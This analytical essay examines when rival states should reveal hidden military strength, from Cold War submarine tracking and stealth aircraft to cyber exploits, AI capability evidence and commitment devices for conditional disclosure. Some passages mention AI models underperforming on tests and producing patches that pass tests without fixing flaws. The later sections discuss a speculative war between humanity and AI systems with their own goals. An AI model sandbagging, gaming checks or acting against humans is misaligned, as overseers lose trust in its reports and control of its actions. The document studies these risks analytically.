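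American officials kept their success in tracking Soviet submarines secret for the reasons the theory gives. The tracking gave warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that the United States could not easily get in other ways, and officials expected the Soviets to fix the problem without much trouble if they learned of it. The general intention to target the submarines was less secret than how well the tracking was going. According to the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), official statements from 1970 onward would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines (SSBNs) were targets.

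John Walker and other spies in the US Navy told Moscow that the United States could track Soviet submarines. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability. The leak did the military damage of a disclosure without bringing any political benefit, so it gives some idea of how much damage a deliberate disclosure would have done.

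The leak was only one reason for the Soviet change. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, notes that better missiles also let the Soviets follow a long-standing preference for defence. Long says the repair required the Soviets to rethink their whole missile submarine design, which was hugely expensive and took a long time. American officials seem to have underestimated how hard this would be, which matters for a theory that predicts disclosure from what officials expect the rival to do.

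By the 1980s the US Navy could again track many Soviet submarines. Its ships towed sensitive sonar near Soviet waters, and its submarines could pick up Soviet ones as they left port. This time senior naval officers discussed the capability openly, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets could not easily build quiet submarines, even if the Soviets knew they needed to. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military industry and convince them that it was too high to climb.

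Long thinks this disclosure was fairly effective in shaping the last years of the competition, but its effect is hard to isolate. Civilian analysts in the West were extremely sceptical of the navy's claims, while Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow took the threat seriously. But Moscow may have believed the public statements because its spies had already stolen proof of them.

*Conceal or Reveal?* treats the submarine case as confirmation of the theory. The change from secrecy to openness fits, since officials' view of the Soviet ability to respond changed in the direction the theory predicts. But the case covers only one rivalry, and much else about it changed between the 1960s and the 1980s.

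### Copying, practice and appearances

A rival may copy a capability as well as counter it. Allison and Herzog (2020) raise this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long in the same journal. Green and Long could count copying as another response, but that would make their prediction less clear, because a rival that is slow to repair its own weakness may be quick to build the same weapon. If the Soviets had learned to track submarines as the Americans did, they could have threatened America's missile submarines. Other countries that learn of a capability may copy it too, and a settlement between two rivals would not bind those countries.

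Holmes, a naval strategist, objects that Green and Long treat weapons and capabilities as the same thing. A capability is the ability to do something, such as hit a ship at a certain distance. With partial disclosure, a state could prove that it has this ability and keep the technical details of the missile and its sensors secret. Holmes admits that judging how much to reveal is tricky. This judgment should be hardest with clandestine capabilities, because a rival that learns only that its submarines can be found already knows to make them quieter.

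Secrecy also has military drawbacks. Holmes points out that forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in strict secrecy in the 1860s. The French army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun had minimal effect on the war with Prussia in 1870.

A state may misjudge its own strength because it keeps secrets from its own officials. Green and Long report that many participants in classified American war games know nothing about the most secret programmes and have to trust that they will work. One person who runs such games called these programmes "magic pixie dust". Before two rivals can compare their estimates of who would win, each has to bring together what its own officials know.

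Observers may also misjudge a display of strength. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck and looked invincible. American ships stored their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive, although their technology was far better. States have exploited such errors. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet Union flew its few M-4 bombers in a way that made the fleet look much larger. American fears of a "bomber gap" faded after U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet bases.

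### Bombers in the open and in secret

Mahnken compares weapons that the United States developed openly with others that it hid. The Soviets could follow the openly developed B-1 bomber for years before it entered service in 1986. The bomber was designed to fly very low to avoid radar. American strategists expected it to make the Soviets spend more on air defence, which already took about 15% of their military budget, and less on weapons that threatened the United States.

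In 1987 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that America's ability to enter Soviet airspace had already made the Soviets invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. That figure covers much more than the response to the B-1 bomber, and the Soviets had long spent heavily on air defence. From 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on it than on nuclear weapons. They were therefore likely to spend heavily anyway, and it is unclear how much the B-1 added. US openness about the bomber may also have helped the Soviets copy it, since the B-1 influenced the design of their Tu-160.

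The United States tried to hide stealth technology, which makes aircraft very hard to detect by radar, and then revealed it in stages. The American press reported on the research in 1975. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly", but gave few details. The F-117 attack aircraft became operational in 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until November 1988. It showed the larger B-2 bomber twelve days later, before that aircraft's first flight.

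Domestic politics influenced these dates. Brown's announcement came during an election campaign and helped answer criticism of President Carter for cancelling the B-1, which President Reagan later revived. The F-117 was also about to need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. Military secrecy mattered too. In 1986 the air force did not use the F-117 against Libya because Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it.

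The Soviets knew about stealth long before they could do much about it. After the F-117 entered service, they increased their air defence budget by 8% a year, but in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence that the Soviets had a system that could counter stealth. Green and Long think the United States may have kept them from countering it by letting them learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how it worked. French intelligence had obtained a list of the Western technology Soviet spies were after, which allegedly helped the Americans decide what to plant.

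The United States also had unusually good information about how quickly the Soviets could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985. In 1985, American intelligence estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. A government without a source like Tolkachev would have to guess how much it could safely reveal.

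Keeping stealth technology secret was expensive and only partly successful. The US Air Force made security its top priority for the B-2, ahead of performance, and secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the bomber's cost. Even so, an engineer at one of the companies involved sold the Soviets information about the B-2's radar.

Of these cases, stealth comes closest to a disclosure of strength without the exploitable detail, but it would still have been a poor basis for settlement odds. The Soviets knew that the technology existed and that the Americans thought it important, but nobody could be sure how effective it was until the F-117 had fought. The aircraft showed its value in extensive use during the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999 the Serbs shot one down and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia.

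### Displays meant to waste a rival's money

In Green and Long's theory, a rival's countermeasure is usually a drawback of disclosure, but Mahnken thinks it can also be the purpose. If a countermeasure would be expensive and of little use, a state may want its rival to build it. Mahnken's criteria for revealing a capability include how much effort the rival would need to counter it and how quickly the revealing state could move on to something new.

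The Soviet MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile suggest how much a rival might waste. The Soviet Union began both expensive programmes in response to American plans for aircraft that would fly very high and fast. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and its bombers switched to flying low, where the new Soviet weapons were of little use. The waste appears to have resulted from changes in American plans, not from deliberate deception.

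The United States used deception in the Homing Overlay Experiment, which tested in 1983 and 1984 whether an interceptor could hit a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test the directors removed the explosives but illuminated the target so that the interceptor's sensors could find it more easily, and officials announced a success. The deception was originally meant to mislead the Soviets about American progress, and later also to make them spend money on defences and countermeasures.

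There is little evidence that the deception worked. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but the recollections Mahnken quotes are about Reagan's public statement, not the test. The Defense Department dropped the deception partly because the early misses made it hard to present the system as reliable. It also feared that the Soviets would lose respect for American technology in general if they discovered the trick.

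Such tricks would make it harder to settle by lottery later. A state that wants its rival to waste money gains when the rival overestimates it, but a settlement lottery requires an estimate that both sides trust. A rival that knows about one staged test has reason to doubt the next genuine one. A demonstration would count as verifiable disclosure only if the rival could check that nobody had helped the weapon succeed.

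### Revealing a capability during a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, are more hopeful than Green and Long about disclosure in a crisis. They describe in words a formal model of an aggressor and a defender who each see the other's gain as their own loss and do not know each other's full strength. The model identifies three situations in which revealing a secret capability is rational:

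- One state is much stronger than its rival, but the rival acts as if the balance were more favourable to it than it is. The stronger state can reveal a capability as a substitute for direct military pressure.
- The two are about equally strong, and one takes large risks, perhaps because its leaders think they are already losing. The other can reveal a capability to make those leaders reconsider.
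- A state's weapons have performed badly in another war, so rivals are lowering their estimates of its strength. It can reveal something new to compensate.

In the first two situations, a state reveals capabilities to correct a mistaken estimate before it leads to war, much as a side would before agreeing on settlement odds. The rival must notice and understand the display, so Jensen and colleagues want governments to accompany it with diplomacy and study how the rival's leaders judge military power.

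The third situation is less likely to yield reliable information. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States because Russian forces have performed poorly in Ukraine. But a state with nothing impressive to reveal would have the same motive to stage a display, so rivals should demand better evidence from a state in this position.

Jensen and colleagues warn that a badly timed disclosure could cause escalation or give the rival time to prepare countermeasures. They identify three situations in which a better estimate would help, but do not say how much military advantage a state would have to lose to outweigh that benefit. Mahnken doubts that unveiling a weapon in a crisis would often override the political motives behind the conflict.

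The study applies its model mainly to imagined crises, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and does not test it on a set of past disclosures. It uses a model because states hide or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record uneven and biased. The model avoids that problem, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions. Jensen and colleagues describe the American and Chinese positions on Taiwan as indivisible, yet consider disclosure only as a way to make one side back down or to gain time for talks.

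### Uncertainty and the outbreak of conflict

Statistical studies can cover far more disputes than case studies. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, tested whether conflict is more or less common when the winner is hard to predict. They measured uncertainty across groups of states, not just between two opponents. Uncertainty is greatest when several powers are about equally strong, because any of them could join a war and change its result. When one power dominates, the outcome is easier to predict.

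They found that greater uncertainty goes with less conflict. *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, reports that when uncertainty across the international system rises from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6% to 9.7%, and the expected number of new conflicts per year falls from about 11 to less than 1. These estimates account for alliances, shared borders, types of government and existing rivalries.

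The first figure is a drop of about 38% and the second is a drop of more than 90%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Results for separate regions are weaker. Higher uncertainty cuts the expected number of regional conflicts per year to about a quarter, but its effect on the likelihood of conflict is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

This finding does not mean that secrecy keeps the peace. Bas and Schub measure how unpredictable a war would be given the distribution of power. They do not measure how far two rivals disagree about the odds, which is what evidence of strength helps to reduce. Rivals who both expect even odds agree, even though they are as uncertain as they can be about the winner. Rivals can also disagree widely while feeling little uncertainty, as when each is 90% sure of winning.

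The reason for this caution also affects whether leaders would accept a lottery. Bas and Schub suggest that leaders hold back because they cannot tell how other states will react and because a war in such conditions could be very costly. A lottery would remove both worries. But leaders who simply dislike gambling with something important may be as reluctant to draw lots for it as to fight over it.

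Schub's *Are You Certain?* looks more directly at what leaders believe, using declassified documents from Cold War crises involving the United States. Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military makes peace more likely when the available information justifies that certainty. But leaders and advisers often think their information is more precise than it is, and then greater certainty can make war more likely. Schub expects this error most often when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in the estimates. A state that hides its strength may therefore make its rival confidently wrong, as Japan did with Russia in 1904, rather than cautious, as the state might have expected.

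## Software exploits and AI systems whose strength is hidden

Soviet engineers needed years to respond to stealth aircraft even after they knew the aircraft existed. A software exploit, a way of using a flaw in software to break in or cause damage, can lose its value much faster because the defender may only have to correct a few lines of code. The disclosure dilemma is therefore extreme for governments that hold exploits. The owner of an advanced AI system has a related problem, because the evidence that would best prove the system's strength could also let a rival copy it.

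### Why showing an exploit uses it up

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, note that a flaw unknown to the software's maker can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of discovering the program.

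A state that threatens to use an exploit cannot show that it isn't bluffing without giving the target enough detail to find and repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay treat this as a commitment problem, because the target cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw alone. They conclude that cyber operations are far better suited to "winning" than to "warning".

Unlike a software exploit, a nuclear missile remains hard to stop even when an enemy knows about it, so the Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace during the Cold War, because each side could see roughly how much damage a war would do.

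If the rival fixed the flaw right after a demonstration, the state would have proved only that it used to have an advantage, and settlement odds that matched current strength would give it nothing for the exploit. In other cases a state might hope to prove its strength while keeping secret any detail the rival could exploit, but here its strength depends on the rival not knowing the detail.

Some exploits survive disclosure for a while, because the attacker has several ways into a network or has hidden devices in hardware that is hard to reach. Green and Long's theory implies that disclosure is more attractive when repair is slow, as in these cases. Criminals who lock a victim's data for ransom also reveal their attack, and they still get paid when the ransom is cheaper than rebuilding the system. A state may also gain from a general reputation for skill. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United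 States probably gained in this way when Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks became public, although many American officials deplored both disclosures for exposing its methods.

### Secret attacks on nuclear command systems

Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about exploits against the sensors, command posts and networks that a country needs to launch its nuclear weapons. An attacker that had secretly disabled such a system would know it did not need to back down in a crisis. The target would also stand firm, because it would not know that it could no longer use the weapons it was relying on.

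Nuclear war is so destructive that disagreement about the odds should rarely prevent a settlement. The exploit is dangerous because it can reduce the damage the attacker expects to suffer. Suppose a disputed prize is worth 1 to each side, and each expects a nuclear war to do it damage worth 10. Neither would fight for the prize, and each knows this about the other. If the attacker then secretly disables the target's missiles, its expected damage might fall to 0.1 and its win probability rise to 0.95. War is now worth 0.85 to the attacker, so it will refuse settlement odds below 0.85. The target still thinks war would do the attacker damage worth 10, so it expects the attacker to accept much lower odds.

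If the target knew the truth, it would give up the whole prize to avoid the war. But if the attacker told the target, the target could restore its missiles, and the attacker's losses from a war would go back to 10.

Gartzke and Lindsay set out six possible outcomes of such a crisis, depending on whether an attacker has really broken into the system and what the target finds.

| What the target finds | No real break-in | Real break-in |
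|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| A break-in it cannot repair in time | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike first | The attacker can coerce the target, or the target may strike first |
| A break-in it believes it has repaired | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

A settlement lottery is most likely to work when the break-in is real and the target knows about it but cannot repair it in time, because both sides then have a similar view of the odds. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that the attacker's advantage would usually be brief, and that the target could repudiate any bargain after the repair. The lottery's result would therefore have to stay binding even after the repair had removed the target's reason for accepting the odds.

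They expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can probably break in and the weak one may not notice. They consider an undiscovered break-in more dangerous than a discovered one, because a target that learns of its weakness may compromise. Other writers mainly fear that a target will fire its weapons when it discovers a break-in.

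This is a theoretical argument about operations that governments keep secret, and other scholars have not settled the question. A roundtable, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes existing ideas about when cyber operations cause nuclear instability as "rife with contradictory suppositions". *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargame study, says that scholars largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives to use nuclear weapons but do not yet know which paths to instability are more likely.

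### How quickly people repair known flaws

Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that discovering an exploit does not always disarm it. Figures from 2026 give some idea of the delay between discovery and repair, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test, CyberGym, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

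Publicly known software flaws receive an identifier called a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches, and finds that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. That percentage can mislead. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate one, because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to issue identifiers. Still, most recorded flaws are not weapons, so a state could not prove much by announcing how many it had found.

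The best public record of what happens after someone reports a software flaw comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic's models search open-source software for flaws, and the company reports some of the findings to the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers another 4,866 findings that were not marked as fixed.

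Anthropic (2026) lists more repairs on its own dashboard for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched. Both sources give the same number of flaws reported to maintainers, but the repaired share is 12% on the dashboard and 4% in the other source. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noted a similar mismatch in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with the dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism relies on an interpretation that Anthropic's figures do not support.

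The patched share had risen since May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to a dashboard notice quoted by Openwall (2026). More than half of the reports in the November ledger were made after the September review, so many maintainers had had little time to act. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by September, nearly three-quarters of those earlier flaws would still have been unpatched two months later.

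Some reports needed no patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 they examined. The figures also don't cover companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, which can use Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software and fix them quietly.

Governments would probably repair flaws faster than overworked volunteers, who may have dozens of unverified reports to read. A defence ministry that had just seen a rival break into its missile network would have one urgent problem and a large staff to work on it. The Glasswing figures are therefore better evidence that known flaws can stay unrepaired than of how long a government would take to repair them.

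Speed also depends on the quality of the repair. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added checks that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying fault. A defender that trusted such a patch would wrongly think it was safe. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, though, and newer models may do better.

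After a maintainer publishes a patch, users still have to install it. The ratings firm Moody's found that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. In the meantime, the patch can help other attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to the rapid use of dangerous exploits rather than a flood of previously unknown flaws, and suspect that attackers are using AI to study patches.

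A state that showed its rival an exploit could therefore end up arming criminals and other governments. If its own hospitals and power stations used the same software, they would be exposed until they installed the patch. L, the total loss from disclosure, includes these losses as well as the lost military advantage.

Keeping an exploit secret does not preserve it for ever, however. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November the ledger listed more than 1,650 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck sees as a sign that others find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. A state deciding whether to disclose an exploit should therefore allow for the chance that it would lose the exploit anyway. Suppose an exploit adds 0.2 to the state's win probability as long as the flaw remains. If the flaw has a 50% chance of lasting until a war when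 kept secret and a 20% chance after disclosure, the exploit adds an average of 0.1 with secrecy and 0.04 with disclosure. L, the loss from disclosure, is then 0.06 rather than 0.2, before counting any harm from other attackers.

AI may also make each exploit matter less, since a state with hundreds could reveal a few and keep the rest secret. But its rival would have to trust that the others existed, and might fix several vulnerabilities with one patch.

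### What would prove an AI system's strength

Reviewers who examine the same flaw can disagree about how dangerous it is. Garrity compared findings that both Anthropic's model Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. They disagreed even though they could examine the software and were not rivals bargaining over a prize. Two governments judging an AI system would have less information.

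An AI system's military strength might lie in finding exploits, planning operations or designing weapons. The table lists several kinds of evidence its owner could offer of that strength, with inferences about what each would show and how a rival could use it.

| Evidence | What it would show | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Ability at the chosen tasks | Prepare for what the system does well |
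| Computing power | Roughly how large a system the owner can train and how many copies it can run | Attack the data centres, or try to cut off their supply of chips and electricity |
| Training methods | Why the system is likely to be capable | Build a similar system, given enough computing power |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Almost everything, because the rival can test the system itself | Use the system, and search for inputs that make it fail |

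A model's weights are the most convincing evidence of its strength, but also the most dangerous to give, because a rival that received them could run the model as soon as it had suitable computers. By contrast, a spy who stole information about the B-2 bomber's radar still left the Soviet Union a long way from having a B-2. An owner would therefore need a very strong reason to prove its strength by sharing the weights.

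Computing power is easier to reveal because rivals can already see some of it. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms run there or how good the resulting system is. Two states with equal computing power could have very different AI systems.

An owner can share an AI model's test scores without revealing much else about it, but the scores depend on how the test is run. Suppose a model scores 95% on a reasoning test with a setup adapted to it and 70% with the standard setup. Both results are genuine, but in a negotiation the owner would want to use the higher score and its rival the lower one. The higher score may better indicate how the model would perform in a war, since the owner would surely use its best setup, but a rival that saw only the standard result would not know how much a better setup could add.

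Models can also underperform on tests, so a low score is weak evidence that a system is weak.

Even a perfect score would not show who would win a war, because, as Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a probability of victory. Tests of finding software flaws, such as CyberGym, are closer to military tasks than abstract puzzles are, but they do not show whether a system could get into a particular network, stay hidden there and disable something that mattered in the war.

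Test results also go out of date. An estimate based on CyberGym scores from early 2025 would have been badly wrong a year and a half later. Rivals that used test results to set settlement odds would have to hold the draw soon after the tests, before either side had a reason to demand new ones.

### States that rely on AI

AI may make war between states more likely by causing them to misjudge each other's strength. The state with the better AI system would often be unable to prove its lead safely, and the other state might not realize it was behind. The risk would be greater if developers kept their best models for internal use, where outsiders cannot test them. Spies inside a rival's leading project could supply much of the missing information.

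Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cites a result from a 2011 article by Fey and Ramsay about disputes in which neither side can prove its strength. A settlement that always keeps the peace then has to satisfy the strongest type that each side could be, and such a settlement exists only when the losses from war are large enough.

Suppose each of two states is equally likely to have a strong or a weak AI programme, and only the state itself knows which. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and states of equal strength have even chances. A strong state then expects to win 65% of the time, averaged over the opponents it might face. It will accept a random draw with even odds instead of war only if its losses from fighting would be worth at least 15% of what is at stake.

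Suppose AI becomes more decisive, so that a strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.95. A strong state then expects to win 72.5% of the time, so it accepts an even draw only if war would cost it at least 0.225. If war costs each state 0.2, an even draw prevents every war in the earlier case, but no lottery does in this one, because two strong states would each demand a 0.525 chance of the prize. If both states could safely prove their strength, they would accept a lottery with matching odds in either case.

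The example assumes that AI will make differences in hidden strength more decisive, which is a conjecture. AI might also help intelligence agencies judge rivals' strength more accurately. The danger of nuclear war would still give both sides a strong reason to settle, unless one side's AI system found a secret way to disable the other's nuclear forces.

Better information could also encourage a preventive war. A state that learned how advanced its rival's AI programme was might attack before the rival became too strong to resist. The rival might promise that it would still honour a settlement once it was stronger, but nobody could hold it to that promise if its AI gave it a decisive advantage. Proof of strength does not solve this commitment problem, and could alert the other state to it.

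### Conflicts with and between AI agents

Goldstein considers a more speculative conflict, between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals. The argument applies to systems with roughly human levels of power, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

Goldstein expects both sides to find it unusually hard to predict who would win such a war. They would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The fighting might be over information or control of the internet, where armies have little experience, and weapons that kill people might not affect machines. People also understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave in surprising ways in conditions that differ from their training.

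These difficulties need not cause a war because, as Goldstein acknowledges, two sides that are equally unsure may still settle on similar odds. The case for disagreement rests on three further claims. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently and so draw different conclusions. Bluffing may work better when so little is known about what AI can do. And human leaders may be overconfident because they can imagine AI systems only as obedient tools. If leaders were certain of victory and the AI systems put their own chances at 40%, the estimates would add up to 1.4. A lottery would then suit both sides only if their combined costs of war were at least 0.4.

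The claim about overconfidence describes an attitude that could change quickly once AI systems began to act against people's interests. The claim about different reasoning seems more durable, and it makes it less likely that sharing all the evidence would bring the estimates together. Goldstein therefore recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AI systems that analyse information in a similar way to humans.

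Two AI agents might agree about the odds more easily than two governments would if their developers trained them on similar data with similar methods, because they might then interpret evidence in similar ways. Clifton adds that AI systems may be relatively transparent to one another, for instance if they can read each other's code. But training could also give them habits that models of rational bargaining leave out. People in experiments often reject an unfair share of a sum of money, even though they then get nothing. An AI agent that had learned this habit, or that had to satisfy human overseers who shared it, might refuse a lottery at odds of 0.2 even if those odds matched its chance of winning a war. These claims about AI agents are conjecture, since none have yet fought or avoided a war.

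Clifton's agenda includes a version of the settlement lottery designed for such parties. For example, two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator could let a single run of it decide who gets the territory. If the first country wins 70% of simulated wars, it has a 70% chance of getting the territory.

The two countries would first have to agree on a simulator, and Clifton warns that this could start another round of bargaining, because each side would favour the simulator that gave it better odds. If the first country's true chance of winning were 0.7 and fighting would lose each side a tenth of the value at stake, settlements based on simulated odds of 0.65 or 0.75 would both be better than war for both sides, but the two countries could still fail to agree on which simulator to use. Clifton suggests asking a trusted third party to estimate the odds from publicly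 observed data, but such data would leave out secret exploits and unreleased AI systems. To include them, each side would have to give the third party the information it most wanted to keep from its rival.

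## Disclosing strength only to a rival who is bound not to exploit it

Rivals could do without a trusted third party if each could bind itself before learning the other's secrets. Clifton proposes such an exchange in the essay that separates a side's strength θ from its secret technology v. One side discloses both θ and v only if the rival has committed to accept a costless lottery that the discloser wins with probability p(θ), and never to use what it learns about v to harm the discloser.

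The two promises deal with different parts of L, the loss from disclosure. The promise not to exploit the secret rules out a sneak attack on a weak point. Fixing the odds in advance removes the danger of a countermeasure, because country 1 has already accepted a lottery at 0.7 and cannot lower the odds afterwards. A software exploit could likewise count towards the odds even if the target repaired the flaw the next day, but the exploit's owner could not use it in later disputes.

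Conditional disclosure could help even Lindsey's strong attacker, which can't prove its strength without revealing its plan. It would disclose to a defender that had already bound itself to settlement odds above 0.56, the value of a surprise attack.

### What binding devices can achieve

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a theorem about such conditional deals. Each player knows its own type and submits a commitment device, meaning anything that reliably carries out a rule, such as a computer program. The device reads the other players' devices, then determines to whom its owner discloses its type and how its owner acts. Every type of a player can submit the same device, so the choice of device reveals nothing about the player's type.

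Let t stand for the types of all players, uj for player j's payoff, and xj(tj) for what j gets on average when its type is tj. A set of payoffs is feasible if some joint plan μ, which may depend on everyone's type and on a random draw, produces it:

xj(tj) = E[uj(t, μ)] for every player j and type tj.

Here E is the average over the types that the other players might be. The payoffs are individually rational if, for each player j, the others have a punishment τ that would leave j no better off, whatever its type and whatever action aj it took in response:

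xj(tj) ≥ max E[uj(t, (aj, τ))], with the maximum taken over aj.

According to the theorem, a set of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it meets both conditions. To produce such an outcome, each device checks whether the others are the ones the deal calls for. If they are, everyone discloses and carries out μ. If one player has submitted something else, the remaining devices disclose nothing to that player and carry out τ.

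The punishers can use τ without knowing the deviator's type, because it works against every type, but they must keep their own types secret because a deviator that knew them could choose a better response. In the two-country model, suppose country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 refuses the deal and country 2 punishes it by rejecting every offer, the resulting war is worth 0.48 to country 1 on average. If country 2 had already disclosed its weak point, country 1 could attack the right place and raise that average to 0.58. The threat of war could not then enforce any deal worth less than 0.58 to country 1.

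The theorem extends a 2013 result by the economist Françoise Forges, in which players have commitment devices but cannot prove their types. Forges's deals must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by claiming to be another. Verifiable disclosure removes this requirement, because a weak country cannot claim a strong country's odds without proof.

### An efficient deal that one side would rather avoid

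The same numbers show who gains from conditional disclosure. Without it, country 1 makes the low offer of 0.2 and fights whenever country 2 is strong. The table compares that outcome with two deals that always keep the peace.

| Outcome | Country 1 | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, low offer | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lottery at 0.7 if strong, 0.2 if weak | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
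| Lottery at 0.7 if strong, 0.3 if weak | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first deal leaves nobody worse off. A strong country 2 gains 0.1 and country 1 gains 0.03 on average. As long as the weak type stays at 0.2, the two countries could set the strong type's odds anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 without making either worse off than before.

The second deal gives each type odds equal to its true chance of winning, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example. It is just as efficient, but country 1 does worse than with no disclosure. Country 1 saves 0.1 in war costs when its opponent is strong (30% of the time) and gives up 0.1 when its opponent is weak (70% of the time). It would welcome these odds only if it thought a strong opponent was at least as likely as a weak one.

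This deal is still an equilibrium under the theorem, because 0.58 is more than the 0.48 that country 1 would get as punishment. The theorem's test for individual rationality is whether a player does at least as well as under the worst punishment the other side could inflict, rather than as well as if nobody had brought devices. A committed country 1 could even threaten to raid one of the two possible weak points at random, although such a raid would leave it worse off on average. That threat would lower the payoff that a strong country 2 could guarantee itself from 0.6 to 0.525, and the theorem would then allow a settlement that gave country 2 only 0.55.

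The original outcome, in which war occurs whenever country 2 is strong, also meets both conditions, so it remains an equilibrium. Clifton reasons that rational agents who fail to disclose conditionally must have been unable to, since an efficient equilibrium is always available to agents who can. But those agents may not choose it, and they may also disagree about which efficient deal to make.

### Programs that check each other

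The theorem's devices recognize each other by identity, so two devices that would make the same decisions but differ in one line of code would punish each other. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program with the same limitation. It cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with an exact copy of itself. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

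A more flexible program could run its counterpart's code to see how it would behave. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε it cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise it simulates its counterpart and does whatever the counterpart does against it. Eventually some program in the chain of simulations cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that decision.

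DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this idea to players with secrets in a program they call εGroundedFairSIRBot. (SIR stands for "strategic information revelation".) With two players it works roughly as follows:

- To choose an action, it first runs the rival's program to see whether the rival would disclose. If not, it carries out the punishment.
- If the rival would disclose, it checks whether the rival would also keep to the deal, and keeps to the deal itself only if so.
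- To decide whether to disclose, it makes the same two checks. It discloses if the rival would disclose and keep to the deal.
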